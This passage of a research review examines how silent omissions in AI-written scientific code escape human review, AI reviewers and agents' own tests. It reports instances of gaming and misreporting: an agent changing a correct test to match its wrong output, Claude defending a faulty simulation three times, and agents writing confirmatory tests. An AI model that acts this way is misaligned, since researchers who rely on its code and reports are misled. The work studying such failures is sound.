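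Names and comments often remain when the code they describe is missing, as with `fit_ridge` and its unused `lam`. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, found a real case in a psychology student's chat logs. The student had asked ChatGPT to implement the signal-processing steps listed in a paper, including one that merges events that are close together. The program, about 40 lines long, had a block with the comment "merge close bursts" that never merged anything. It also smoothed the signal over a window twice as long as it should have been. The student accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

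A deleted term is harder to notice in a large rewrite. Programmers often compare two versions of a file with a tool that marks every deleted and added line. A reader who opens only the new file sees no deletions. If an assistant deletes only the penalty, the tool marks one line, and the reader will probably wonder about it. If the assistant rewrites a 250-line script, the same deletion is one of perhaps 250, most of them harmless because the code reappears in another form.

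Another researcher in O'Brien's study gave ChatGPT about 250 lines of camera-control code and asked for a new feature. The new script lacked the logic that turned the cameras on. The researcher found out the next day because there was no data from the night. ChatGPT had dropped lines from this researcher's code before, but the researcher had not compared the two versions. A missing penalty is harder to notice than missing recordings because it leaves no such gap in the output.

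### Experiments on missing and wrong code

Much of the experimental evidence comes from spreadsheets, where formulas serve as code. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Students working alone found 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%. When the groups met, they only pooled errors that members had already found.

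If all the errors had been equally easy to find and the students had missed them independently, three students together would have found 1 − 0.37³, or 95%, of them. The groups' lower figure suggests that members of a group tended to miss the same errors. A second or third reader therefore catches fewer additional errors than the individual rate implies, although Panko found that groups helped most with the hardest types of error.

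Omissions seem to be among the hardest errors for people to notice. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments, but adds that the rate for omissions "tends to be very low", especially when the person who made the error had misunderstood the situation. In one experiment it describes, omissions were 31% of participants' errors. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), inspectors find close to 90% of errors only when these are simple typing and pointing errors in short formulas. People find about half of logical errors in mathematics, and far fewer omissions. The research behind these statements about omissions dates mostly from the 1980s, so the ranking is more reliable than any exact rate.

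In program code, an omission can be about as easy to find as a wrong line. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 programmers reviewed code with two planted defects. Fifty found a missing `break` statement and 52 found a corner-case mistake, so about half missed each defect. A missing `break` is a local fault, because the surrounding lines lead an experienced programmer to expect one.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a study of the Chromium OS project, found that reviewers were more likely to catch vulnerabilities they could recognise from a few lines of code, such as a failure to release a resource. They were more likely to miss those that required running the code or understanding a larger part of it, such as faulty input validation.

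A missing penalty resembles the second group. A least-squares fit works without a penalty, so readers can only know to expect one from the paper, the request or another file. An experiment could test this by giving half the readers a ridge regression without its penalty and the other half the same regression with λ wrongly scaled, then comparing how many in each half notice the error.

### How scientists check code from an assistant

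These experiments asked people to look for errors, but in ordinary work many scientists may not read the code at all. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from researchers, most of them at American universities. Each account described one task, how the researcher used an AI tool for it and how they judged the result. The percentages below refer to the 506 accounts that were clear enough to classify, and many accounts mentioned more than one check. The right-hand column applies each check to the ridge example.

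| Check | Share of accounts | Would it reveal the missing penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | No |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% | Only if the reader knows roughly what weights to expect |
| Reading the code | 19.4% | Only if the reader remembers the penalty |
| Looking at a plot | 16.2% | Unlikely, because most predictions barely change |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% | Yes, if that result includes the penalty |
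| Automated tests | 2.8% | Only if a test depends on the penalty |
| Review by another person | 2.0% | Only if that person remembers the penalty |
| Calculating by hand | 1.2% | Yes, if the calculation includes the penalty |

People may have made checks they did not mention, so the true shares could be higher. O'Brien and colleagues also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account mentioned something like a unit test. They distinguish checks that stay within the exchange between the researcher and the AI from those that use independent evidence, such as a hand calculation or another implementation. The most common checks are of the first kind. Some researchers did better. For example, one tried the generated code on a much smaller data set with a known regression result.

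Researchers also rated how confident they were that they could evaluate the output. This confidence barely correlated with the number of checks they reported (r = 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). So a scientist's assurance that the code is fine is poor evidence that anyone has checked it thoroughly.

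The accounts date from July and August 2025, when 62% of these researchers mainly used ChatGPT and 1.4% mainly used Claude Code. Coding agents now commonly run their code before handing it over. When they do, the most common human check in the survey largely repeats what the agent has already done.

### Reproducing a result without finding its errors

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested error detection in a randomised experiment, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science article with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further checks on the findings. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT, without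 reading the article or looking at the code and data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Known errors missed (approximate) | 78% | 82% | 93% |

A major error was one that could affect the article's claims. The known errors were those the organisers had identified beforehand, such as wrongly merged data, missing variables and control variables that differed between the article and the code. Teams missed 85% of these known errors on average. The last row combines that average with the differences Brodeur and colleagues estimated between the three arms.

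Nearly all the human-only teams reproduced the published numbers, but they missed most of the known errors. A team can do both because rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty result. For example, if the penalty term was left out of a regression before publication, anyone who runs the original program will still get the published weights.

The effect of AI assistance is less clear. After adjustment for differences between the teams, AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than human-only teams, but the gap in the share of known errors missed was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the AI-led results are weak evidence about current agents. The human-only results are less dated. Those teams had no financial incentive to do well, but they were explicitly told to look for errors, unlike an ordinary reader.

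### False summits and silent drift

Readers without the necessary expertise cannot see some faults, however carefully they look. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics or heat transfer used AI assistants to simulate the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon, on copper foil in a furnace. Chiang and He call a simulation a "false summit" if it converges and looks plausible but implements the wrong physics. A beginner takes it for a finished model, and only someone with more expertise can see the fault.

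One omission concerned θ, the fraction of the copper that graphene already covers. New graphene can form only on bare copper, so in simplified form

dθ/dt = R_dep (1 − θ) − R_etch θ

where R_dep is the rate of deposition and R_etch is the rate at which hydrogen removes graphene. In Chiang and He's model, R_dep is about 19 times R_etch, so the coverage settles at 19/20, or 0.95. Claude Opus 4.6 left out the factor (1 − θ), even though the conversation had repeatedly covered self-limiting growth and the instructions asked for an equation that kept the coverage bounded. Without that factor, the equation balances only at θ = 19, which is impossible. A program that capped the coverage at 1 would hide this and show a fully covered surface.

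A later version restored the factor but inverted the formula for gas density. The coverage then reached 0.985 within half a second, about 200 times too fast. That value is only 4% above the correct final coverage, and the simulation converged and conserved mass almost perfectly. To notice the error, a reader had to know that growth should take roughly 100 seconds. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it three times with plausible arguments about reaction rates. Chiang and He eventually found the errors by comparing the code with published equations by hand, term by term.

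Both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models also left the gas density out of the equation for methane transport. The density falls to about a quarter of its initial value as the gas heats up, so omitting it created a false dip in methane near the copper, where a real reaction would also consume methane. Switching off the reaction was a useful check, because the methane should then stay almost uniform.

Chiang and He use "silent drift" for an unverified value or assumption that passes unnoticed from one stage of a project to the next. In one case, GPT-5.4 set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The check at that stage could not detect the error because it tested whether the speed at the centre of the tube was twice the inlet speed, and that ratio is the same at any inlet speed. The error remained through 13 more prompts. An independent calculation from the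 gas flow, pressure, temperature and tube size would have revealed it immediately.

The work took place in April and May 2026 and involved one beginner and one type of furnace, so it doesn't provide a general error rate. Explicit instructions drawn from the literature reduced the number of prompts needed for the last stage by 91% with GPT and 64% with Claude. But the missing (1 − θ) factor and the inverted density formula both appeared in the version of the project that had those instructions.

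### More code for each reviewer

Even experts need time to review code. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that software inspectors working alone find 40% to 60% of errors, and fewer if they rush. AI assistants increase the amount of code people have to read. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and 77.8% said that more pull requests (proposed code changes) had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

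He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

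The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. About half continued to receive an approval without comment. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers have more code to check for a missing line.

The pattern is less uniform in projects closer to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research and development projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. For the heaviest users of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early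 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference.

Developers at the company made more reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) than before, but reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, even though human review declined. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts miss some defects. Reverts are an especially poor measure of silent errors, because developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem with it.

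Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes crash and 10 have silent errors. If developers revert 15 of the crashing changes and none of the others, the revert rate is 1.5%. Now suppose 40 of 2,000 AI-written changes crash and 60 have silent errors, and developers revert 30 of the crashing ones. The revert rate is still 1.5%, although the silent error rate has tripled from 1% to 3%.

He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same developer in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change and found no sign of an increase. Silent errors can take far longer to surface, as most of the silent bugs in PyTorch did.

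## Whether AI reviewers notice a missing term

At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review expanded as human review declined. How well this shift works for silent errors depends on whether AI reviewers notice what is missing. Published estimates of their recall range from 0% to 100%. The studies differ in who made the errors, what the reviewer could compare the work with, and whether it could run anything. Several did not count false alarms.

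### Missing from the code or missing from the paper

A reviewer that sees only the one remaining line of the shortened `fit_ridge`, without the function's name or the request, cannot tell whether it is a correct least-squares fit or a faulty ridge regression. Its recall on this fault therefore equals its false-positive rate, which is no better than guessing. To do better, it needs a document that mentions the penalty.

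Baumgärtner and Gurevych measured how much such a document helps. They added 543 planted mismatches to their 92 real ones, mostly by having GPT-5 make small changes to the code of published research projects. They then gave 22 models a paper with its code and asked them to list the mismatches. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best on the real ones, finding 46.7%. Without the paper, the average recall of the eight best models fell from 39.9% to 20.8%. They still found some mismatches, probably because many projects include a summary of the paper and because well-known papers may have been in the models' training data.

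Recall also depended on which side the missing detail was on. The table shows the percentage of mismatches, real and planted combined, that three of the best models found.

| Model | Step missing from the code (67 cases) | Code differs from the paper (475) | Detail missing from the paper (93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1 | 68.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 70.1 | 63.8 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.7 | 56.4 | 41.9 |

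A reviewer can find a step missing from the code by checking the code for each step in the paper, but to find a detail missing from the paper, the reviewer has to decide which of the code's many undocumented details matter. A missing ridge penalty belongs in the left-hand column if the paper gives it and the code lacks it, and in the right-hand column if the original code has it but the paper never mentions it. In the second case, an assistant that works from the paper alone will probably leave the penalty out. The 70% is probably too high for natural omissions, because only 12 of the 67 cases were real and GPT-5 had planted many of the others itself.

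Missed mismatches were a bigger problem than false alarms. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand the mismatches that models reported in 20 papers but that were not already in their collection, and found that 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were genuine. One of Gemini's three false alarms occurred because the software that converted the paper to text dropped a term from a formula, so the model compared correct code with an incorrect formula. Including the known cases, the 20 papers had 129 mismatches, and none of the three models in this check found more than 56% of them.

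Long inputs made mismatches harder to find. GPT-5 found 78% of them when all the relevant code lay within the first 32,000 tokens of its input, but 51% when some of it came after the first 131,000.

One test seems to contradict the table, because omissions were the hardest errors to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The first version of the test was too easy, and only deletions made the errors hard to find. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100, more than any other system. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One of these was a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, they might have tried many measures and reported only those that worked.

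The two results are compatible. Litvak's reviewers saw only the altered paper, without the deleted text, whereas for the results in the left-hand column of the table, the paper still described the missing step.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) explains the general problem that a reviewer can challenge what is on the page, but has to think of a missing item before questioning its absence. No procedure can therefore guarantee that an unknown list is complete, although a reviewer may happen to notice a gap. Knowing how many items to expect helps. If the specification requires two terms in the objective and the code has one, a reviewer who has never heard of ridge regression can tell that a term is missing, but needs more information to fix the code.

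The same weakness appears in reviews of code changes. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix problems in real software projects. Of these, 101 failed hidden tests, and 76 of those lacked some required behaviour. One patch was supposed to make the web framework Django reject values other than true and false in a certain kind of query, but it still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to True. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, accepted all nine omissions in a trial set when it had only the patch as evidence.

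A patch would help a reviewer notice the missing penalty term in the `fit_ridge` rewrite, because it marks the term as deleted. When an assistant writes a new program and never includes the penalty, the patch has no deletion to mark.

### Recall and false alarms

Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, built a test that separates finding flaws from suspecting everything. A backtest runs a trading strategy on past prices to estimate how well it would have done. The test has 48 sound backtests, each with a flawed twin that differs in one detail of method. In one flawed version, for example, the program decides whether to buy by using a return that lies in the future. DeepSeek V4 Flash reviewed the code under three sets of instructions:

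| Instructions | Flawed backtests flagged | Sound backtests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Look for flaws | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| The same, with a list of eight types of flaw | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| The list, with a warning that sound backtests are common | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Under the general instructions, the model flagged more sound backtests than flawed ones. When the instructions named the types of flaw, it flagged fewer sound backtests and more flawed ones. It improved most on a flaw in data preparation, which it found in one of six cases without the list and in all six with it. The warning removed the remaining false alarms, but it was known to be true because the test was designed so that half the backtests were sound. A reviewer of real programs does not know how many are faulty, and so cannot be sure that such a warning is justified.

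Four models received the third set of instructions. Three of them had 100% recall, so recall alone does not distinguish them, but their false-positive rates were 0% for DeepSeek, 17% for GPT-4.1 mini and 79% for GPT-4o mini. Most of the false alarms flagged a legitimate safeguard, such as a line that charged realistic trading costs. Current reviewers may make the same kind of mistake, but the exact rates will not carry over to them, because these models are small or old and the backtests are synthetic.

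Instructions mattered just as much for scientific code. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a preregistered study, Zhaohe Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs to solve individual steps of SciCode problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then reviewed each program eight times without seeing any tests, and a program counted as flagged if the reviewer reported a serious fault at least once. When the task description presented the whole research problem, the reviewer flagged 87.7% of the 81 programs that failed SciCode's tests and 68.7% of the 150 that passed. It sometimes objected that a program solved only one step, which was all the program had to do. When Dong rewrote the description to name the single step and left the programs unchanged, the rates fell to 72.8% for the failing programs and 36.0% for the passing ones.

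In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, 20 of them faulty, those last two rates would produce about 15 true alarms and 353 false ones. Some flags on passing programs may be justified, since SciCode's tests have defects, but someone would still have to check them all. A single reading flagged 61.7% of the failing programs and 19.8% of the passing ones, which is a better trade-off when faults are rare.

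Haiku also reviewed its own programs. Under the rewritten task it flagged about 26% of the failing programs and 18% of the passing ones, so its objections were only weak evidence that a program was wrong. Because Haiku is a small model, this comparison can't show how much of the weakness comes from reviewing its own work.

Dong also tested the reviewer on short general-purpose functions, again written by Haiku. Of these, 110 passed the tests that Haiku could see but failed hidden ones, and 150 passed both. With eight readings, the reviewer flagged 30.0% of the faulty functions and 16.0% of the correct ones. Adding a sentence to its rules that told it to find what the visible tests did not cover raised these rates to 60.9% and 36.7%. This general instruction increased both recall and false alarms, whereas the list of named flaws in the backtest study increased recall and reduced false alarms.

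A single reading caught 10.7% of the faulty functions. Eight readings together caught about half the 60% (1 − 0.893⁸) they would have caught if they had missed faults independently, because they tended to miss the same errors, as Panko's students did. Different models complement one another better, as the rise from 71 to 93 in Litvak's test suggests, but using more reviewers also adds more false alarms. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody checked whether the 440 or so that matched no planted error were right.

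False alarms about missing code are a known problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts the reasons models give for rejecting correct programs. In one category, the model faults the code for not meeting a requirement that the specification never stated. In another, it claims that the logic is wrong or that steps are missing, often without an example that would prove it. A reviewer that assumes every fit needs regularisation could make either mistake with a correct least-squares fit.

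### Planted and natural errors

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports the highest recall among these tests on research papers. Its CRED benchmark tests whether AI systems can find errors in economics papers that estimate the effects of a policy. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, about 18 months later, the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

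The 99% recall is for papers with a single planted error. Recall fell when a paper contained several, which is normal if real projects have six or more mismatches each. There is also no matching figure for false alarms, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott assessed precision (the share of reported errors that are real) with an older model, Codex 5.5. They add that the systems' stated confidence is still too unreliable to decide which papers need no human review.

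Better models explain part of the conflict. The two best models in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's comparison came out in August 2025 and February 2026, so newer models might well do better on the same mismatches. But the 30.0% in Dong's tests comes from a model of the same generation as Codex 5.6 Sol, and the faults in those tests arose naturally as Haiku wrote the functions.

Dong also planted faults in correct functions and gave them to the same reviewer. It flagged 90 of the 92 altered functions, compared with 33 of the 110 natural faults. It flagged only 11 of the 92 originals. The planted and natural faults came from different programming problems, which may account for some of the gap. Another model could also tell the planted faults from the natural ones with 97% accuracy on the items it classified, so they differed in some recognisable way. In Baumgärtner and Gurevych's tests, GPT-5 also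 did better on planted mismatches, finding 70.0% of them and 41.3% of the real ones, although it had an advantage on the planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such advantage, found 56.4% of the planted mismatches and 46.7% of the real ones.

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a checking tool that had a similar difficulty. The tool prompts a small model with 66 fixed questions about scientific Python code, such as whether a program scales its data before setting aside the test set. It gave the right answer on 97.7% of its own test files. On published research code, 62% of its warnings were right for the papers used to refine the questions and 54% for new papers. The first figure measures accuracy and the others precision, so they are not strictly comparable. The tool also found a published speech program that accepted a random seed but never used it, so repeating a run with the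 same seed could give a different result. This closely resembles the unused `lam` in `fit_ridge`, and a similar question could check whether `lam` reaches the objective.

Planted faults may be easier to notice because they usually contradict something definite, while natural ones often arise where the specification is unclear. Three groups of models missed 57 of Dong's 110 natural faults in all 20 readings. Two models later judged that in 44 of the 57, the task description did not determine the answer the hidden tests required. That judgement is weak evidence by itself because it came after the results, it reversed an earlier classification of the same faults, and one of the two models had run the study.

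An experiment gives the judgement some support. For 32 of those 44 faults, a model added a rule about the unclear case to the task description. The reviewer then correctly diagnosed nine of them, up from none. Adding text of the same length without a useful rule made no difference. In all nine cases, the added rule agreed with the hidden tests. The nine faults came from only five programming problems, so the result could still be due to chance.

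### Reviewers that run code

Running code can help AI reviewers find mathematical and numerical errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same detailed instructions in two settings, a single step without tools and Claude Code, where it could run scripts. On the astrophysics papers, the tools raised detection of mathematical errors from 55% to 71% and of numerical errors from 79% to 91%. On the machine learning papers, which had fewer statements to check this way, the tools made no significant difference for either type of error.

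When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced the detailed instructions with one sentence asking for a referee report, Claude Code wrote no scripts for the astrophysics papers, although it had the tools to do so. It found 29% of all the planted errors, compared with 61% under the detailed instructions. Mathematical objections needed the most checking. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical objections to unaltered astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those to unaltered machine learning papers.

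Dong tested whether a reviewer could find a wrong result when it had the code as well as the report. Dong took 74 small reports, each with its program, run log and results file, and planted one fault in a copy of each. In 49 copies, the report, results and log disagreed somewhere. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three. A rule-based check that traced every reported number back to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent copies and none of the 25 consistent ones.

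GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of those 25 and had a sound reason for 21 of them, usually after working out the result from the code. For example, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. It also flagged 12 of the 74 unaltered reports, and 8 of those flags identified real mistakes Dong had made when preparing the reports.

A missing penalty is harder to catch in this way than any of those faults. Dong's programs were correct, so a calculation based on the code gave the right answer. If the code lacks the penalty, any calculation based on it gives the same wrong weights, (1.50, −0.50). The reviewer has to calculate from the ridge formula instead, which gives (0.56, 0.38).

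AI reviewers do very well when they are given the result of a decisive test. In an experiment with 122 patches, Guo and colleagues first gave GPT-4.1 an organised summary of each patch and the task's requirements. It caught 69% of the faulty patches but also rejected 62% of the good ones. When they added the results of the official hidden tests, it made no mistakes. New scientific code rarely comes with such tests, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write some. Patches that failed a generated test were faulty 82% of the time, but those that passed were correct only 30% of the time.

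### What a reviewer needs to notice an absent penalty

A reviewer that knows what to look for can easily find an omission. Guo and colleagues took 15 correct patches and removed a necessary piece of logic from each, leaving code that still ran. GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these omissions and Llama-3.1-8B caught 7%. When told in a note what was missing, both models caught all of them.

However, the note has to be right. On real patches, an automatic process wrote notes about possible gaps without checking them. With these notes, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty patches in the trial set but rejected 86% of the good ones.

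A reviewer can easily write an accurate note about a penalty if the specification includes the formula. The reviewer can list every term in the objective before looking at the code, then find the line that computes each one. In the shortened `fit_ridge`, the call to `lstsq` accounts for the misfit, but nothing accounts for the penalty. The reviewer also has to check that each term reaches the number that the program minimises.

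The list has to come from outside the code under review. For a new program it comes from the paper or the request, and for an edit it usually comes from the old version of the file. The reviewer also needs every file that contributes to the objective, preferably without a hundred thousand tokens of other material. If the penalty isn't written down anywhere, the reviewer can only ask whether the model should have one.

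None of these studies specifically tested whether reviewers notice a dropped penalty. A fair test would present each unpenalised program twice, once with a request for ridge regression and once with a request for ordinary least squares. The share flagged with the ridge request would be the recall, and the share flagged with the least-squares request would be the false-positive rate. A reviewer that checks the code against the request would flag the program only when ridge was requested, while one that objects to every unpenalised fit would flag it both times.

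## Whether an assistant's own tests catch the error

A coding agent can write and run tests on its own program, so it could find a missing term before anyone reviews the code. But the agent also has to supply the expected answers, and if it has misunderstood the method, those answers may contain the same mistake as the program.

### One mistake in both the code and the test

Suppose a paper defines the ridge objective with the average squared error, as in the worked example, and an agent overlooks the division by n. It writes this function and this test:

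```python
def fit_ridge(X, y, lam=0.1):
    A = X.T @ X + lam * np.eye(X.shape[1])
    return np.linalg.solve(A, X.T @ y)

def test_fit_ridge(X, y):
    expected = np.linalg.inv(X.T @ X + 0.1 * np.eye(2)) @ (X.T @ y)
    assert np.allclose(fit_ridge(X, y), expected)
```

With 100 observations, the function returns weights of (1.41, −0.41), while the correct weights are (0.56, 0.38). The test passes because it uses the same wrong formula and gets the same wrong weights. It looks independent only because it inverts the matrix instead of calling `solve`. The test can catch later changes to the program, such as deleting the penalty, which changes the weights to (1.50, −0.50), but it can't show that the program was wrong from the start.

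An agent can also repeat an error in a variance calculation when it writes the test. The squared deviations of 2, 4 and 6 from their mean add up to 8, so the sample variance, which divides by n − 1, is 4. An agent that wrongly divides by n gets 2.67, and will probably put 2.67 as the correct answer in its test.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes how an agent can write both a program and its tests from the same wrong reading of the specification, so that the two agree with each other but conflict with the specification. The paper adds that even an agent that implements everything correctly may test only the behaviour it thought of. Its tests may then still pass if another agent later removes a required behaviour they don't check, such as a penalty.

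Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much existing code influences the tests a model writes. Five models wrote programs for three collections of Python tasks. The researchers kept at most one faulty program per task for each model and excluded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, so the remaining faults approximate silent errors. A fault counted as caught if a generated test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The models caught about 14% of the faults when they wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when they wrote them in a new conversation with only the task description.

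Models shown both the description and the code did hardly better than models shown only the code, which suggests that they relied mostly on the code. Telling them to reason step by step or to double-check the tests did not help. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when told to double-check them and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set caught more faults. Tests based on the description were often less likely to trigger the faulty behaviour, so their advantage probably came from more accurate expected answers. These models are small or old, and they missed three-quarters of the faults even when they had not seen the code.

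*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models saw faulty code, only 2.98% of the tests they wrote failed on that code and passed on the repaired version. Reasoning models tended to write more tests that treated the faulty behavior as correct.

### What agents' tests contain

Agents often run a program and look at the result without stating what it should be. An agent that prints the weights 1.50 and −0.50 still has to recognise that they are wrong. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts by six models to fix real Python projects. In the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its test files contained an average of five assertions, which are statements that fail if a condition is false, and 20 statements that printed a value. Print statements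 outnumbered assertions for every model that wrote enough tests to compare.

Asking for more tests made little difference to the number of tasks solved. GPT-5.2 solved 359 of 500 tasks and wrote new test files for only 2.4% of them. When Chen and colleagues told it to write tests, it did so for nearly all the tasks and again solved 359.

A pass on the agent's own tests is also weak evidence that its code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend programs in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the pass rate on the hidden tests averaged 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one. If the previous stage had gone wrong, 24.5% of the stages with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests, because agents rarely noticed their earlier errors.

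*VerifierBench* (2026) uses the term "confirmatory self-testing" for tests that use only cases the code already accepts. In one example, an agent's program treated a missing optional argument as empty, although the documentation gave it a default value. Every self-test with a valid solution supplied the argument, so none revealed the fault. A ridge function that applied any `lam` the user supplied but ignored the default of 0.1 would also pass such tests.

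### The finite element study

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) measured separately how well models write scientific programs and how well they test them. The 17 tasks used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates how the pieces deform together. They included metals that harden as they bend, thin plates and vibrating solids, and each task came with a detailed specification.

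Fifteen models, none able to run code, attempted each task five times. In one part of the study, they wrote a program whose output had to match a reference program's on a fixed set of inputs. In the other, they wrote tests from a description of what each test should check. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program assigned to it. The table shows six of the models.

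| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

The two columns use different criteria, so the 37-point gap between Fable's scores doesn't measure how much worse it is at testing than at programming. But the models do rank differently on the two tasks. Fable was first at writing correct programs and eighth at writing tests, while Luna was eleventh at programming and third at testing. On two versions of a plate-bending task, all ten of Fable's programs were correct but none of its tests succeeded. On a task about the interpolation formulas for a triangular piece, Astra wrote no correct program in five attempts, but all its tests succeeded.

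Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run and revise their code in two agent systems. SimpleAgent could only run Python and submit a program, and it could submit only if its latest run had ended without an error. OpenHands had many more tools and internet access.

They measured reliability in two ways. Pass@3 estimates the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct, and Pass³ estimates the chance that all three are. If c of the five attempts at a task are correct, then

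Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3)/C(5, 3),  Pass³ = C(c, 3)/C(5, 3)

where C(a, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from a, and C(5, 3) is 10. Suppose three of the five attempts are correct. Any group of three must then include at least one correct attempt, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten groups consists entirely of correct attempts, so Pass³ is 10%.

Averaged over the 17 tasks, Claude Opus 5 in SimpleAgent had a Pass@3 (at least one of three programs correct) of 96.5% and a Pass³ (all three correct) of 77.1%. A high Pass@3 helps only a user who can tell which of the three programs is right, which requires a good test. A user who asked for one program and accepted it would have got a correct one 85.9% of the time.

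Running code did not always make a model more reliable. With SimpleAgent, Luna's Pass@3 (at least one of three attempts correct) rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, but its Pass³ (all three correct) stayed at about 38%. No model scored above 78.8% on Pass³ in either system.

### Why wrong programs passed the agents' checks

The agents submitted a program in 926 of 1,020 trials, and 249 of these programs (27%) were wrong. In all 249 cases, the agent had checked its work in some way. Hamdi and colleagues identified six weaknesses in the checks, and one trial could have several.

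| Weakness | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a regular cube. The program failed on a distorted shape. |
| Generic consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted a program for the same task because a matrix was symmetric and the solid responded correctly to rigid movement. It also failed on a distorted shape. |
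| Error shared by code and test | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a property of a metal and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results. |
| Test changed to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| Untested late edit | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed. The new version gave a negative total for a quantity that can only accumulate. |
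| Tolerance too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. |

Poor coverage and generic checks occurred together in 55% of the cases. A generic check tests a property that many wrong programs also have. In the ridge example, an agent could confirm that XᵀX is symmetric, that the weights are finite and that doubling y doubles the weights. All three are true with or without the penalty.

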